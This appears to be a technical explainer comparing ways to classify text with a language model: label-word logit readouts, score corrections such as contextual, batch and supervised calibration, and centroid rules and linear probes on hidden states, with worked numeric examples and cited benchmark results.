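# Classifying text with a language model: label-word scores, centroid rules and linear probes compared

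## How a prompted language model turns a text into a label

Text classification is the task of giving a text one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "sports" or "business" for a news story. A large language model, a neural network that predicts the next word or word fragment in a text, can do this without any training on the task. The user puts the review into a prompt that ends where the label should go, then chooses the label by comparing the scores the model gives to a few candidate next words. Those scores depend on one long list of numbers called the hidden state. A user who has access to the hidden state and some reviews with known labels can instead fit a classification rule to it directly, which often gives different labels from the word scores.

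### From the review to the hidden state

*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses the example prompt "I like this movie. Sentiment:", whose correct label is "positive". A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, partly by drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. The last token of this prompt is the colon, and after the final layer its vector can contain information from the whole review and from the word "Sentiment", which sets the task.

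A final normalisation then rescales the vector to a standard size. In Alibaba's Qwen models, which anyone can download, this step divides each number in the vector by the root mean square of all of them and multiplies the result by a learned weight.

A hidden state is the vector that a model holds for one token position at one layer. Unless stated otherwise, the term means the vector at the last prompt token, after the last layer and the final normalisation, written h. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) and Peng and Nuchged's *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) both use the vector at this point. A single multiplication turns h into the scores of all tokens, and the vector before the final normalisation would generally give different scores.

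Many prompts also contain demonstrations, which are solved examples (a review, then its label) placed before the text to be classified. Using them is called in-context learning. Yang and colleagues put eight in most of their prompts. Demonstrations change the hidden state at the final colon, and therefore the scores, without changing the model's weights.

### From the hidden state to a label

The output head is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is that token's un-embedding vector and is as long as the hidden state. To score a token, the model multiplies each number in h by the number in the same position in the token's row, then adds up the products. This sum, the dot product of the two vectors, is the token's logit. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, has 36 layers, 4,096 numbers in each hidden state and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens (Garcia, 2026, *The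 Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*), so its output head has more than 600 million entries.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If z_v is the logit of token v, then

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w),

where the sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary. The results are positive and add up to one. A token with a higher logit always gets a higher probability, so softmax never changes which token comes first.

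The classifier's designer picks a label word for each class, a token such as "positive" or "negative", and the classifier compares only the scores of those words. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classification without task-specific training, uses single characters as label words. It runs the model once per text, takes the logits of those characters at the last position, applies softmax to them alone and picks the highest. Label words should be single tokens, because a longer label has no single logit.

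The output head is the same for every prompt, and the label words only determine which of its rows the classifier uses. *Learning to Read Out* separates the head's effect from that of the hidden state by taking hidden states from one stage of a model's training and decoding them with the output head from another stage, so any change in the logits comes from the head.

Three rules for turning h into a label recur in the research:

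- The output-head readout picks the class whose label word has the highest logit; it needs a prompt and the label-word scores, and no labelled examples.
- The centroid rule picks the class whose average hidden state is nearest to h; it needs labelled examples and access to hidden states.
- A linear probe picks the class by a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights fitted to labelled examples while the model stays fixed; it needs the same two things as the centroid rule.

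Score correction, which the literature calls calibration, is a refinement of the readout that adjusts the label-word scores after the model has run.

### The boundary that a rule draws

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096. Let the unembedding vector of "positive" be (3, 1) and that of "negative" be (1, 2). A review with the hidden state (2, 1) then gets a "positive" logit of 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 and a "negative" logit of 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. Softmax over these two logits gives "positive" a probability of about 95%. The same calculation for some other hidden states gives the following results.

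| Hidden state | Logit of "positive" | Logit of "negative" | Difference | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 7 | 4 | 3 | positive |
| (1, 3) | 6 | 7 | −1 | negative |
| (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 0 | tie |
| (3, 3) | 12 | 9 | 3 | positive |

A quicker way to compute the difference column is to use the label-difference vector, which is one un-embedding vector minus the other, here (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). Its dot product with the hidden state is the difference between the two logits, so the readout is tied wherever that product is zero. In this two-dimensional example, those points form the decision boundary, a straight line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). The label-difference vector is perpendicular to this line, so it is the boundary's normal vector.

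If each hidden state had three numbers, the boundary would be a flat plane. With 4,096 numbers, it is a hyperplane, a flat surface of 4,095 dimensions. The arithmetic is the same, and the normal vector still determines which way the surface faces.

In the last row of the table, the hidden state moves from (2, 1) to (3, 3), parallel to the boundary. Both logits rise by 5, so their difference stays at 3 and the label cannot change. With two label words, the readout therefore uses only one direction in the space of hidden states. With four label words it uses three directions, as Peng and Nuchged work out. Information about the review that lies elsewhere in h does not affect the choice between the label words at this last step.

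The centroid rule and the probe also separate two classes by a hyperplane, but labelled examples determine where it goes. If the average positive review lies at (2, 3) and the average negative one at (2, −3), then the review at (1, 3), which the readout classifies as negative, is at distance 1 from the positive average and about 6 from the negative one, so the centroid rule classifies it as positive. A probe computes w · h + b, the form that *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The fitted vector w is perpendicular to the probe's boundary, and the number b shifts the boundary away from the origin.

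### Three things called "the model's answer"

A study may report the model's answer as the label word with the highest score, the token with the highest score in the whole vocabulary, or the answer in the text the model writes. Accuracy can differ greatly between these methods. Garcia asked Qwen3-8B to count items in a passage. The highest-scoring of nine digits was right 13.7% of the time, barely above the 11% expected from guessing. The highest-scoring token in the full vocabulary was never right. The written text contained the right number in 7.2% of cases, presumably because the model can start with some other token and write the number later.

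Film reviews show the same pattern with a wider spread. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, on a standard set of review sentences. With minimal prompts without instructions, comparing the two label words gave 69.2% accuracy, while searching the written text for a label gave 4.1%. The second figure is far below the 50% expected from guessing because the model mostly continued writing about the film, and text without a label counts as wrong. Prompts that stated the task and the permitted labels raised the figures to 85.4% and 72.7%.

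The probabilities explain much of this. Under the minimal prompts, "negative" had an average probability of 0.6% and "positive" 1.9%, so about 97.5% of the probability lay on other tokens. Rescaled to add up to 100%, those averages become 25% and 75%, which looks fairly confident. Pecher and colleagues regard decisions based on such small values as close to random, which seems too strong as a general claim. The 69.2% result is well above chance, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B reached 82.6% with label probabilities below 0.5%.

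Researchers adopted the label-word comparison because early models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that nobody could interpret their completions. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that ranking the options by probability made sense for those models. Instruction tuning, which is further training on following requests, made completions easier to interpret. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores heavily misrepresent the written answers of instruction-tuned models.

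Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, describe two ways the first token of a reply can fail to give the model's answer. A reply may begin "I believe the answer is A", so that its first token isn't a label. Or it may begin "A possible answer could be C", where the first token looks like a label but is an article. They address this by starting the reply for the model with a phrase that ends in "my answer is:". On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, this raised the label-word accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B from 33.9% to 72.1%. The other seven models gained only 0.2 to 6.5 points on that test. The rule and the questions stayed the same, but the phrase changed the last token, where the scores are taken, and therefore the hidden state.

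The three answers can also coincide. Peng and Nuchged asked five models that accept speech to name a speaker's emotion from four listed options, each a single token. In all ten combinations of model and recordings, the emitted answer and the best-scoring option had accuracies within 0.0001 of each other. If a prompt reliably produces a label as the first token, the choice of answer makes little difference, and it is easy to check whether a given prompt does this.

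### What a commercial interface returns

Someone who reaches a model only through a company's interface always gets the text, but whether they also get token scores depends on the provider and the model. OpenAI has an optional setting that returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax probabilities, along with the text. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove it unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no such setting, so they return no token scores. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it.

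Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. It lists the log-probability settings as ignored, so the layer returns only text. By contrast, Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that the Gemini interface on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, would return the probability of the chosen token and of its top alternatives.

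A list of top alternatives includes the highest-scoring token in the vocabulary. Whether it also includes the label words depends on the prompt, and a label word with a probability of half a percent may well be missing. None of these outputs includes the hidden state, so the centroid rule and the linear probe need a model whose weights the user can run, which is why nearly all the measurements come from open-weight models.

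### How much the choice of rule can change

Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, gave Qwen3.5-9B logic puzzles with three possible answers, "true", "false" and "unknown", in equal numbers. Classifying by the label-word logits at the point where the answer should begin gave an accuracy of 0.573, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached 0.972. A third method, which adds up the log-probabilities of every token in the complete answer string, scored 0.333, no better than guessing. When the puzzles used a different vocabulary, it chose "unknown" 999 times out of 1,000. An evaluator who saw only that result would conclude that the model cannot do the logic.

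The probe has an advantage over the label words because it alone learned from puzzles with known answers. Its score also dropped more when the vocabulary changed, falling to 0.830 while the logits stayed at 0.574. But training alone cannot explain the gap, because probes that Yan and colleagues fitted to randomly shuffled labels stayed at chance. The hidden states must therefore contain something that tracks the right answer, though this result doesn't show whether the model uses it.

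Older models show a similar pattern with the centroid rule. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) tested six models, from GPT2-XL (2019) to Llama 3 (2024), on ten classification datasets. It measured performance by macro F1, an average over the classes that gives rare and common classes equal weight. The centroid rule's relative gain was up to about 100% over the plain readout and roughly 20% over the best alternative method.

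The gap varies widely between models. Across Peng and Nuchged's ten speech conditions, generated answers were right 47.4% of the time on average, and a linear reading of the hidden state was right 75.2% of the time. On one set of acted recordings, Microsoft's Phi-4-MM scored 27.9% by its answers, hardly better than guessing among four emotions, and 72.2% by its hidden states. The gap was much smaller for Audio-Flamingo-3, which scored 90.6% by its answers and 94.9% by its hidden states on the same recordings.

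## Reading the label from the output head and correcting its scores

Anyone who can obtain label-word scores can use the output-head readout immediately, because the vectors that define its boundary come with the model. But the model learned those vectors by predicting words, and the boundary often favours one label regardless of the text. Since 2021, researchers have proposed several score corrections to remove this bias. Most shift the boundary without rotating it, which is enough for some tasks but doesn't help with others.

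### The boundary between label words

With E_a for the un-embedding vector of label word a and z_a = h · E_a for its logit, the boundary between labels a and b is

h · (E_a − E_b) = 0.

Some output heads add a fixed number to each token's logit, which moves this hyperplane off the origin but doesn't turn it. Both un-embedding vectors come mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Pretraining adjusts the vector of "positive" to suit every place where that word might come next, including blood-test results as well as film reviews. It doesn't ensure that "positive" minus "negative" is the best direction for separating good reviews from bad ones after a particular prompt. Switching to "good" and "bad" gives a different direction, but it is also fixed in advance.

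With n labels, take one as the reference, call it label 0, and subtract its logit from all the others:

m_c = z_c − z_0 = h · (E_c − E_0).

Subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change which one is largest, so these n − 1 differences determine the label. They also determine the label probabilities when the classifier applies softmax to the label words alone, since m_c = ln(p_c / p_0). Rating film reviews on a five-point scale therefore depends on four numbers, computed from a hidden state that contains several thousand numbers.

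### Where label bias comes from

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed how strongly a prompt can favour one label. They gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 four demonstrations and asked it to classify film-review sentences from SST-2, which has equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Reordering the demonstrations could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

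This was partly because GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt. It also favoured labels near the end of the prompt, and this effect could outweigh the first. When three positive demonstrations were followed by one negative, nearly 90% of the predictions were negative. Finally, it favoured words common in ordinary text. On DBPedia, a dataset of encyclopedia articles from 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 label words, the correlation between a word's frequency and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67.

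Balancing the labels in the prompt doesn't remove all of this. In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) built four sets of demonstrations for sorting news into world, sports, business and technology. All four had the same labels in the same order, but the articles in each set leaned towards one topic. On 100 test articles, 25 per class, GPT-J (an open-weight model from 2021) gave "business" an average probability of 34% after the set that leaned towards business and 25% after the one that leaned towards world news. The average for "technology" ranged from 18% to 28%.

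Synonyms cause a different problem, because they split a class's probability among several words, and a comparison of single words counts only one of them. Suppose a model gives "positive" 20%, "good" 15%, "great" 15% and "negative" 30%. The words of praise total 50%, but comparing only "positive" with "negative" picks "negative". *Yuan 1.0* (2021), which describes a Chinese language model with 245 billion parameters, expands each label into five synonyms for this reason. It reports a large improvement on a two-way sentiment task, but it applied a score correction at the same time, so it is unclear how much the synonyms contributed. Synonyms also let a classifier use more of the hidden state. If it adds up the probabilities of five words for each of two classes, its decision depends on nine logit differences instead of one.

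### Dividing by the score of an empty text

Zhao and colleagues found that these biases typically just shift the model's output. For one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 classified far too many reviews as positive at the usual threshold of 50%. Raising the threshold to 68% gave 94% accuracy with the same probabilities.

Finding the right threshold normally takes labelled examples. Their contextual correction (contextual calibration in the literature) avoids this by running the prompt with a text that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label the same probability. In one example, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The classifier then divides each label's probability for a real text by its probability for the empty one:

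corrected score of label y = p(y | text) / p(y | "N/A").

Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. The method needs only a few extra runs per prompt and no labelled examples beyond the demonstrations. It raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points.

Suppose the model assigns a review logits of 2.0 for label a and 1.4 for label b. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.646 and 0.354, so the readout picks label a. If the probabilities for the empty text are 0.7 for label a and 0.3 for label b, dividing by these gives corrected scores of 0.646 / 0.7 = 0.92 and 0.354 / 0.3 = 1.18, and the prediction changes to label b.

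Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. Writing c_a and c_b for the probabilities that the empty text receives, label a wins after the correction only if

z_a − z_b > ln(c_a / c_b).

Here the right-hand side is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, and the gap between the logits is only 0.6.

### Whether the correction turns the boundary

Papers disagree about whether this division rotates the decision boundary or only shifts it. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* says that contextual correction rotates the boundary, within limits. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, also describe a rotation. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, say that contextual correction and similar methods can only shift the boundary.

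For hidden states, Gundem and colleagues are right. Substituting z = h · E into the inequality above gives the corrected boundary

h · (E_a − E_b) = ln(c_a / c_b).

The normal vector is still E_a − E_b, and only the constant on the right has changed. The same holds for each pair of labels when there are more than two.

Zhou and colleagues describe the same correction using a plot that places each text by its two label scores, p_a on one axis and p_b on the other. The uncorrected boundary is the diagonal p_a = p_b. With the numbers above, the correction rotates this line about the origin to p_a = 2.33 p_b. If the two probabilities add up to one, however, all the texts lie on a single line segment, and the rotation only moves the threshold on p_a from 0.5 to 0.7.

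The rotation in *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* would occur if the classifier multiplied the logits by the correction factors, because the normal vector would then be a weighted difference of E_a and E_b. But the paper defines the correction on probabilities, as did Zhao and colleagues, who explain that such adjustments usually apply to logits but that OpenAI's interface gave them only probabilities.

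Dividing the probabilities and dividing the logits can give different labels. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "positive" had the vector (3, 1) and "negative" had (1, 2). Dividing the probabilities by 0.7 and 0.3 leaves the normal vector at (2, −1), while dividing the logits by the same numbers would change it to about (0.95, −5.24). The review at (2, 1) has logits of 7 and 4, a gap of 3, so it easily stays positive under the correction that Zhao and colleagues use, which divides the probabilities. Dividing the logits would make them 10 and 13.3, and the label would become negative.

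Some corrections subtract the estimated bias instead. With two labels whose probabilities add up to one, this makes no difference, because either way label a wins exactly when p_a exceeds c_a. Subtracting from logits, or from logarithms of probabilities, is also a pure shift for any number of labels. But subtracting from plain probabilities bends the boundary once there are three labels or more. Suppose the estimated biases of labels a, b and c are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3:

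| Probabilities of a, b, c | Scores after dividing | Label | Scores after subtracting | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00, 1.25, 0.83 | b | 0.00, 0.05, −0.05 | b |
| 0.64, 0.32, 0.04 | 1.28, 1.60, 0.13 | b | 0.14, 0.12, −0.26 | a |

In both rows a is twice as probable as b, so the gap between their logits is the same, ln 2. Division treats the two texts alike. Subtraction switches from b to a because the probability of the third label has fallen. The subtractive boundary between a and b is

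exp(z_a) − exp(z_b) = (c_a − c_b) × (exp(z_a) + exp(z_b) + exp(z_c)),

which is a curved surface in the space of hidden states and depends on the third label's logit. Zhao and colleagues tried subtraction too, and found that it worked less well than division for classification.

### Better estimates of the bias

Contextual correction depends on the empty text being neutral, which it sometimes isn't. Zhou and colleagues tested QNLI, a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two strings match, and the model favours the label for "answers the question". Dividing by these skewed scores introduces a new bias. The accuracy of PaLM 2-S, the small version of a 2023 Google model, fell from 81.2% to 56.9%.

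Domain-context correction, proposed by Fei and colleagues in 2023, replaces "N/A" with random words from texts of the same kind. The classifier averages the label probabilities over about 20 such word strings and divides by the average. This takes some unlabelled text and about 20 extra runs. The method did somewhat better on QNLI, at 65.6%, but still far worse than the uncorrected readout. Zhou and colleagues suspect that random words can form accidental links with the demonstrations.

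Jang and colleagues estimate the bias from the demonstrations. Their method removes each demonstration in turn and has the model classify its text using the rest, once as written and once with the words shuffled. It then divides the label probabilities for a new text by the average of all these probabilities. On GPT-J, this raised the average macro F1 over 27 datasets from 0.48 to 0.60. With "N/A" in place of the shuffled texts, the average was only 0.49, so most of the gain came from using shuffled texts instead of "N/A".

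Batch correction, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, uses the real texts. It averages each label's score over a batch of M unlabelled texts and removes that average:

corrected score of label y = score(y | text) − (1/M) Σ_i score(y | text_i).

The batch-correction paper calls the scores logits in one place and probabilities in another. If they are log-probabilities, the formula only shifts them. Gundem and colleagues instead divide by the average probability, which is also a shift in log-probabilities. With two labels, their version classifies a review as positive if its probability of "positive" is above the batch average. Batch correction needs no labeled texts and no extra runs, and about ten texts were enough for strong results.

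The correction assumes that the classes are roughly equal in size. If nine in ten reviews are positive and the model classifies them correctly, the correction raises the threshold for "positive" towards 90% and starts to create errors.

Over 13 tasks, with one demonstration per class, batch correction raised the average accuracy of PaLM 2-S from 66.2% to 74.4%. Contextual correction lowered it to 62.4% and domain-context correction to 65.0%. On the larger PaLM 2-L, all three raised the average, from 75.2% to 77.8% (contextual), 76.9% (domain-context) and 81.1% (batch). Zhou and colleagues also fitted one number, the strength of the batch correction, to labelled examples, which added about one percentage point on PaLM 2-S.

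### Fitting the correction to data

Prototypical correction, by Han and colleagues, drops the assumption that the bias is a constant. It collects the label probabilities of many unlabelled texts and fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to them, one cluster per class:

P(p) = Σ_j α_j N(p | μ_j, Σ_j),

where p is the list of label probabilities, N is the normal distribution, and each cluster j has a weight α_j, a centre μ_j and a spread Σ_j. The method then matches clusters to labels and gives each new text the label of its likeliest cluster. The boundary between two such clusters can curve. Zhou and colleagues found the method unstable: it needed more than 500 texts to settle, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it took PaLM 2-L from 90.0% down to 64.4%, with large swings between runs.

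Abbas, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration*, use labelled examples instead. Their method, LinC, computes

softmax(A p + b),

and learns the matrix A and the vector b by minimising the prediction error on labelled texts. The name is misleading, because LinC's "linear probe" reads the probabilities of the label words and never touches the hidden state. It therefore works through any interface that returns those probabilities, which a linear probe in the usual sense cannot do.

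Abbas and colleagues say that five extra labelled examples can be enough, which was true on one dataset, but their main GPT-J experiments used between 30 and 300. The average accuracy over seven datasets was as follows:

| Model and demonstrations | Uncorrected | Contextual | LinC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 43.1% | 50.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-J, eight | 69.7% | 71.4% | 76.4% |
| Llama-2-13B, none | 54.3% | 62.2% | 70.2% |
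| Llama-2-13B, eight | 79.4% | 79.9% | 81.2% |

The advantage is large without demonstrations and small for the stronger model with eight demonstrations. Some of it may come from tuning. Abbas and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each experiment and tried several random seeds to find better demonstrations for the fitting stage, while contextual correction has nothing comparable to tune.

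Extra labelled examples can also be added to the prompt as demonstrations, but this helped less than fitting LinC to them in a test on SST-2 with GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model. Starting from four demonstrations, adding ten more raised accuracy from 66.3% to 68.9%, while fitting LinC to the same ten raised it to 86.2%. On GPT-J, LinC's averages were close to the published results of prototypical correction, which used 500 to 3,000 texts. They were much higher when both methods used the same number of texts.

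LinC also aims at confidence calibration, so that a stated probability of 80% is right about 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share that was right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Zero is perfect. Without demonstrations, the errors were:

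| Dataset | GPT-J: uncorrected | GPT-J: contextual | GPT-J: LinC | Llama-2-13B: uncorrected | Llama-2-13B: contextual | Llama-2-13B: LinC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, 2 classes) | 0.059 | 0.197 | 0.046 | 0.177 | 0.094 | 0.126 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, 5 classes) | 0.225 | 0.093 | 0.097 | 0.176 | 0.168 | 0.110 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 0.286 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 0.129 | 0.079 | 0.094 |
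| TREC (question types) | 0.293 | 0.111 | 0.161 | 0.214 | 0.182 | 0.078 |
| DBPedia (article topics) | 0.271 | 0.228 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.174 | 0.112 |
| RTE (does one text imply another) | 0.047 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| Subj (fact or opinion) | – | – | – | 0.318 | 0.266 | 0.119 |

LinC has the lowest error in eight of the 13 cases. It has the highest error on RTE with Llama-2, where the uncorrected probabilities were already good. Contextual correction more than tripled GPT-J's error on SST-2, so a method that makes labels fairer can make the probabilities worse.

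### When a shift isn't enough

If a classifier with two labels is right only 30% of the time because its scores point the wrong way, no threshold will do much better than guessing. Gundem and colleagues use this case to motivate Supervised Calibration, which fits a weight as well as a constant for each label other than the reference:

L_c = w_c m_c + b_c.

The classifier picks the label with the highest L, with the reference label's L set to zero. Setting every w_c to 1 gives the shift-only methods. If w_c is negative, a higher original score makes the label less likely to be chosen.

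The method gets its training data from the demonstrations by putting some of them in the prompt, having the model score the rest, and repeating this with other selections. It needs no further labelled examples, but it needs at least one demonstration per class and many more runs of the model. With eight demonstrations, classifying 256 texts took 43 to 260 seconds, depending on how many selections it averaged over, compared with about 11 seconds for the simpler corrections. To avoid overfitting, a constraint keeps the weights close to the original scores when the model does well on the demonstrations left out of the prompt.

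With two labels, Supervised Calibration can still only shift the boundary or swap its sides. With three or more it can turn some of them. The boundary between labels c and d has the normal vector

w_c (E_c − E_0) − w_d (E_d − E_0),

which points along E_c − E_d only if the two weights are equal. Even then, the new direction is a combination of the label-difference vectors and cannot leave the space that they span.

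Gundem and colleagues compared the methods on nine datasets with eight demonstrations. The average macro F1 scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 47.0 | 53.9 | 50.3 | 60.9 | 69.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 60.8 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 60.5 | 68.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 61.9 | 53.7 | 54.5 | 60.2 | 72.8 |

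These three open-weight models date from 2023 and 2024, and on two of them every older correction did worse on average than no correction.

The individual datasets show how a shift can fail or succeed. On tweets that may contain hate speech, Qwen2's uncorrected accuracy was 61.3% in every run, which is what a classifier would score by giving every tweet the more common label. After contextual correction it was 38.7% in every run, the score for giving every tweet the other label. The correction had moved the threshold from one side of all the tweets' scores to the other. On Subj, which separates factual from opinionated sentences, Qwen2 also began by giving every text the same label, for an accuracy of 46.1%. Batch correction raised this to 77.0% just by moving the threshold, so the single score that the readout uses already separated most of the texts correctly.

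On SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment, shifting the scores did not help Qwen2. Its accuracy was 24.3% without correction and stayed there with the three older corrections. Gundem and colleagues report that Supervised Calibration raised it to 43.5%. A version with all weights fixed at 1 scored 22.3%, so the gain depends on the weights.

Gundem and colleagues credit the reversal of the boundary. For "negative" against "very negative", the average fitted weight was −0.19 and the constant −1.29. With these values, the corrected score selects "negative" only when the original score is below about −6.8, so it selects "very negative" for most plausible scores. For this pair, the method seems mainly to have learned to ignore an uninformative score. The problem also depends on the model. On the same dataset, contextual correction raised Mistral from 23.1% to 54.2%, compared with 48.5% for Supervised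 Calibration, although contextual correction had a much lower macro F1.

Older corrections can still lower accuracy on newer models. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, tested two true-or-false tasks built from meaningless strings, so that a model had to learn the rule from the demonstrations. On one, which involves spotting duplicates, contextual correction lowered accuracy from 0.69 to 0.60 for Llama 3.1-8B and from 0.73 to 0.60 for Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model. On the other, both models already scored 0.98 or more, and the correction changed nothing. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute the drop to overcorrection caused by a poor estimate of the bias.

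A user with no labelled examples therefore cannot tell whether a correction has helped. A few dozen labelled examples are enough to check this and to fit a correction.

### Corrected labels and written answers

A score correction changes the label the classifier reports but not what the model writes. In the worked example above, label a still has the higher logit after the correction, so a model that writes the more likely of the two words will write a while the corrected classifier reports b. If a system shows users the model's text but stores the corrected label, the two can conflict.

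A model's first-token scores and its written answer can disagree even without any correction. For longer answers, Zhao and colleagues adjusted only the first token's scores, because they considered GPT-3's output "highly deterministic" after that token. This was reasonable for their tasks, which had short answers such as the name of an airline, but it provides little evidence about instruction-tuned models. *My Answer is C* found that the first-token scores of such models can misrepresent the written answer.

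Corrections can't repair this kind of mismatch, because they adjust only the scores of the label words. Those words sometimes hold only a small share of the probability, as they did under the minimal film-review prompts of Pecher and colleagues. A correction then redistributes that share among the label words but doesn't change the remaining probability, which determines most of what the model writes.

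### What no correction can recover

Two reviews with hidden states h and h + v, where v is perpendicular to every label-difference vector, have the same differences between label scores and therefore the same label probabilities. Any correction that uses only those probabilities must give both reviews the same label, whether it divides, subtracts, fits clusters or learns a matrix. In the two-dimensional example, the hidden states (2, 1) and (3, 3) are such a pair. If one review is positive and the other negative, every such correction gets one of them wrong.

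This limits how well a correction can perform, however much labelled data is available. A correction can use only n − 1 numbers, so its best possible performance depends on how much of the relevant information lies along the label-difference vectors. For Qwen2 on Subj, much of it did. In the logic puzzles of Yan and colleagues, a linear probe did far better than the three label words. A correction might have narrowed that gap, but it would have had only two numbers per puzzle to use.

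Scoring more words, such as synonyms, raises the best achievable accuracy because the classifier can then use more directions in the hidden state. The centroid rule (Hidden Calibration in the literature) and the linear probe use the whole hidden state.

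## Fitting a centroid rule or a linear probe to hidden states

To fit either rule, a user puts each labelled text into a prompt and saves one hidden state per text. The user then fits a boundary to those states, sets its threshold and tests it on texts not used in the fitting.

### Preparing the hidden states

Some labelled texts have to be set aside before fitting begins. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), which fits probes to seven open-weight models, uses 70% of its examples for training, 15% for validation (choosing settings) and 15% for the final test. Each emotion's share of the examples is the same in all three sets.

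Every text then goes into the same prompt template. Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, put a short description before the text and a question after it. The prompt for a tweet, for instance, ends with "Is this tweet ironic? Answer with Yes or No. Answer:". They compared wordings on two datasets. With small training sets, templates with little or no instruction lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, while complete instructions in different words gave results within about 5 points of each other. If the prompts at test time will contain demonstrations, the training prompts need them too, and each training prompt takes the label of its final text.

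The user runs the model once per prompt and saves the vector at the last prompt token. When texts of different lengths run together, the software pads the shorter ones, so the last position may hold padding instead of the final colon. The software may also return the last layer's state already normalised. Hugging Face's Transformers library does this for Llama and Qwen models, but it doesn't normalise the states from earlier layers. Normalising the last state again changes it without raising an error. To check the saved vector, the user can multiply it by the output head, which should reproduce the model's logits.

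The last layer is the right choice for a comparison with the output-head readout, because both rules then start from the same vector. If accuracy is the only goal, another layer may be better. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that sentiment probes do best in the middle layers and get worse towards the last. But *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) reports that in MiniLM, a small model that turns sentences into vectors, accuracy rose with every layer and jumped at the last, the layer its training had optimised.

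The layer is therefore a setting to choose on validation texts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, fitted 1,024 preliminary probes, one for each attention head (a part of a layer that gathers information from earlier tokens), and kept the locations whose probes did best on validation data. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* reports that its choice of layer was not fully separate from the test data, so its accuracies may be somewhat too high.

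Combining several prompts and layers can also help. Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, 2026) fitted probes to RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model that fills in missing words, using 512 labelled texts per task. Over 11 datasets, a probe on the last layer averaged 87.2% without a prompt and 90.1% with one. A probe that used 16 prompts and 12 layers averaged 92.5%, but required running the model 16 times per text.

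The next step is to scale the hidden states. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) shifts and rescales each number in the hidden state to have mean zero and variance one, using a shift and scale computed from the training set alone and applied unchanged to new data. Scaling doesn't always help. Buckmann and Hill first converted hidden states into principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, in descending order of variance. When they gave all components equal variance, accuracy dropped earlier and further as they added more components, because most of the later ones had little to do with the labels.

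### Three ways to fit a boundary

Let μ_a and μ_b be the average hidden states of classes a and b. The centroid rule chooses a if h is nearer to μ_a:

‖h − μ_a‖² < ‖h − μ_b‖².

Multiplying out both sides, as *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (2026) does, makes the term ‖h‖² cancel and leaves

h · (μ_a − μ_b) > (‖μ_a‖² − ‖μ_b‖²) / 2.

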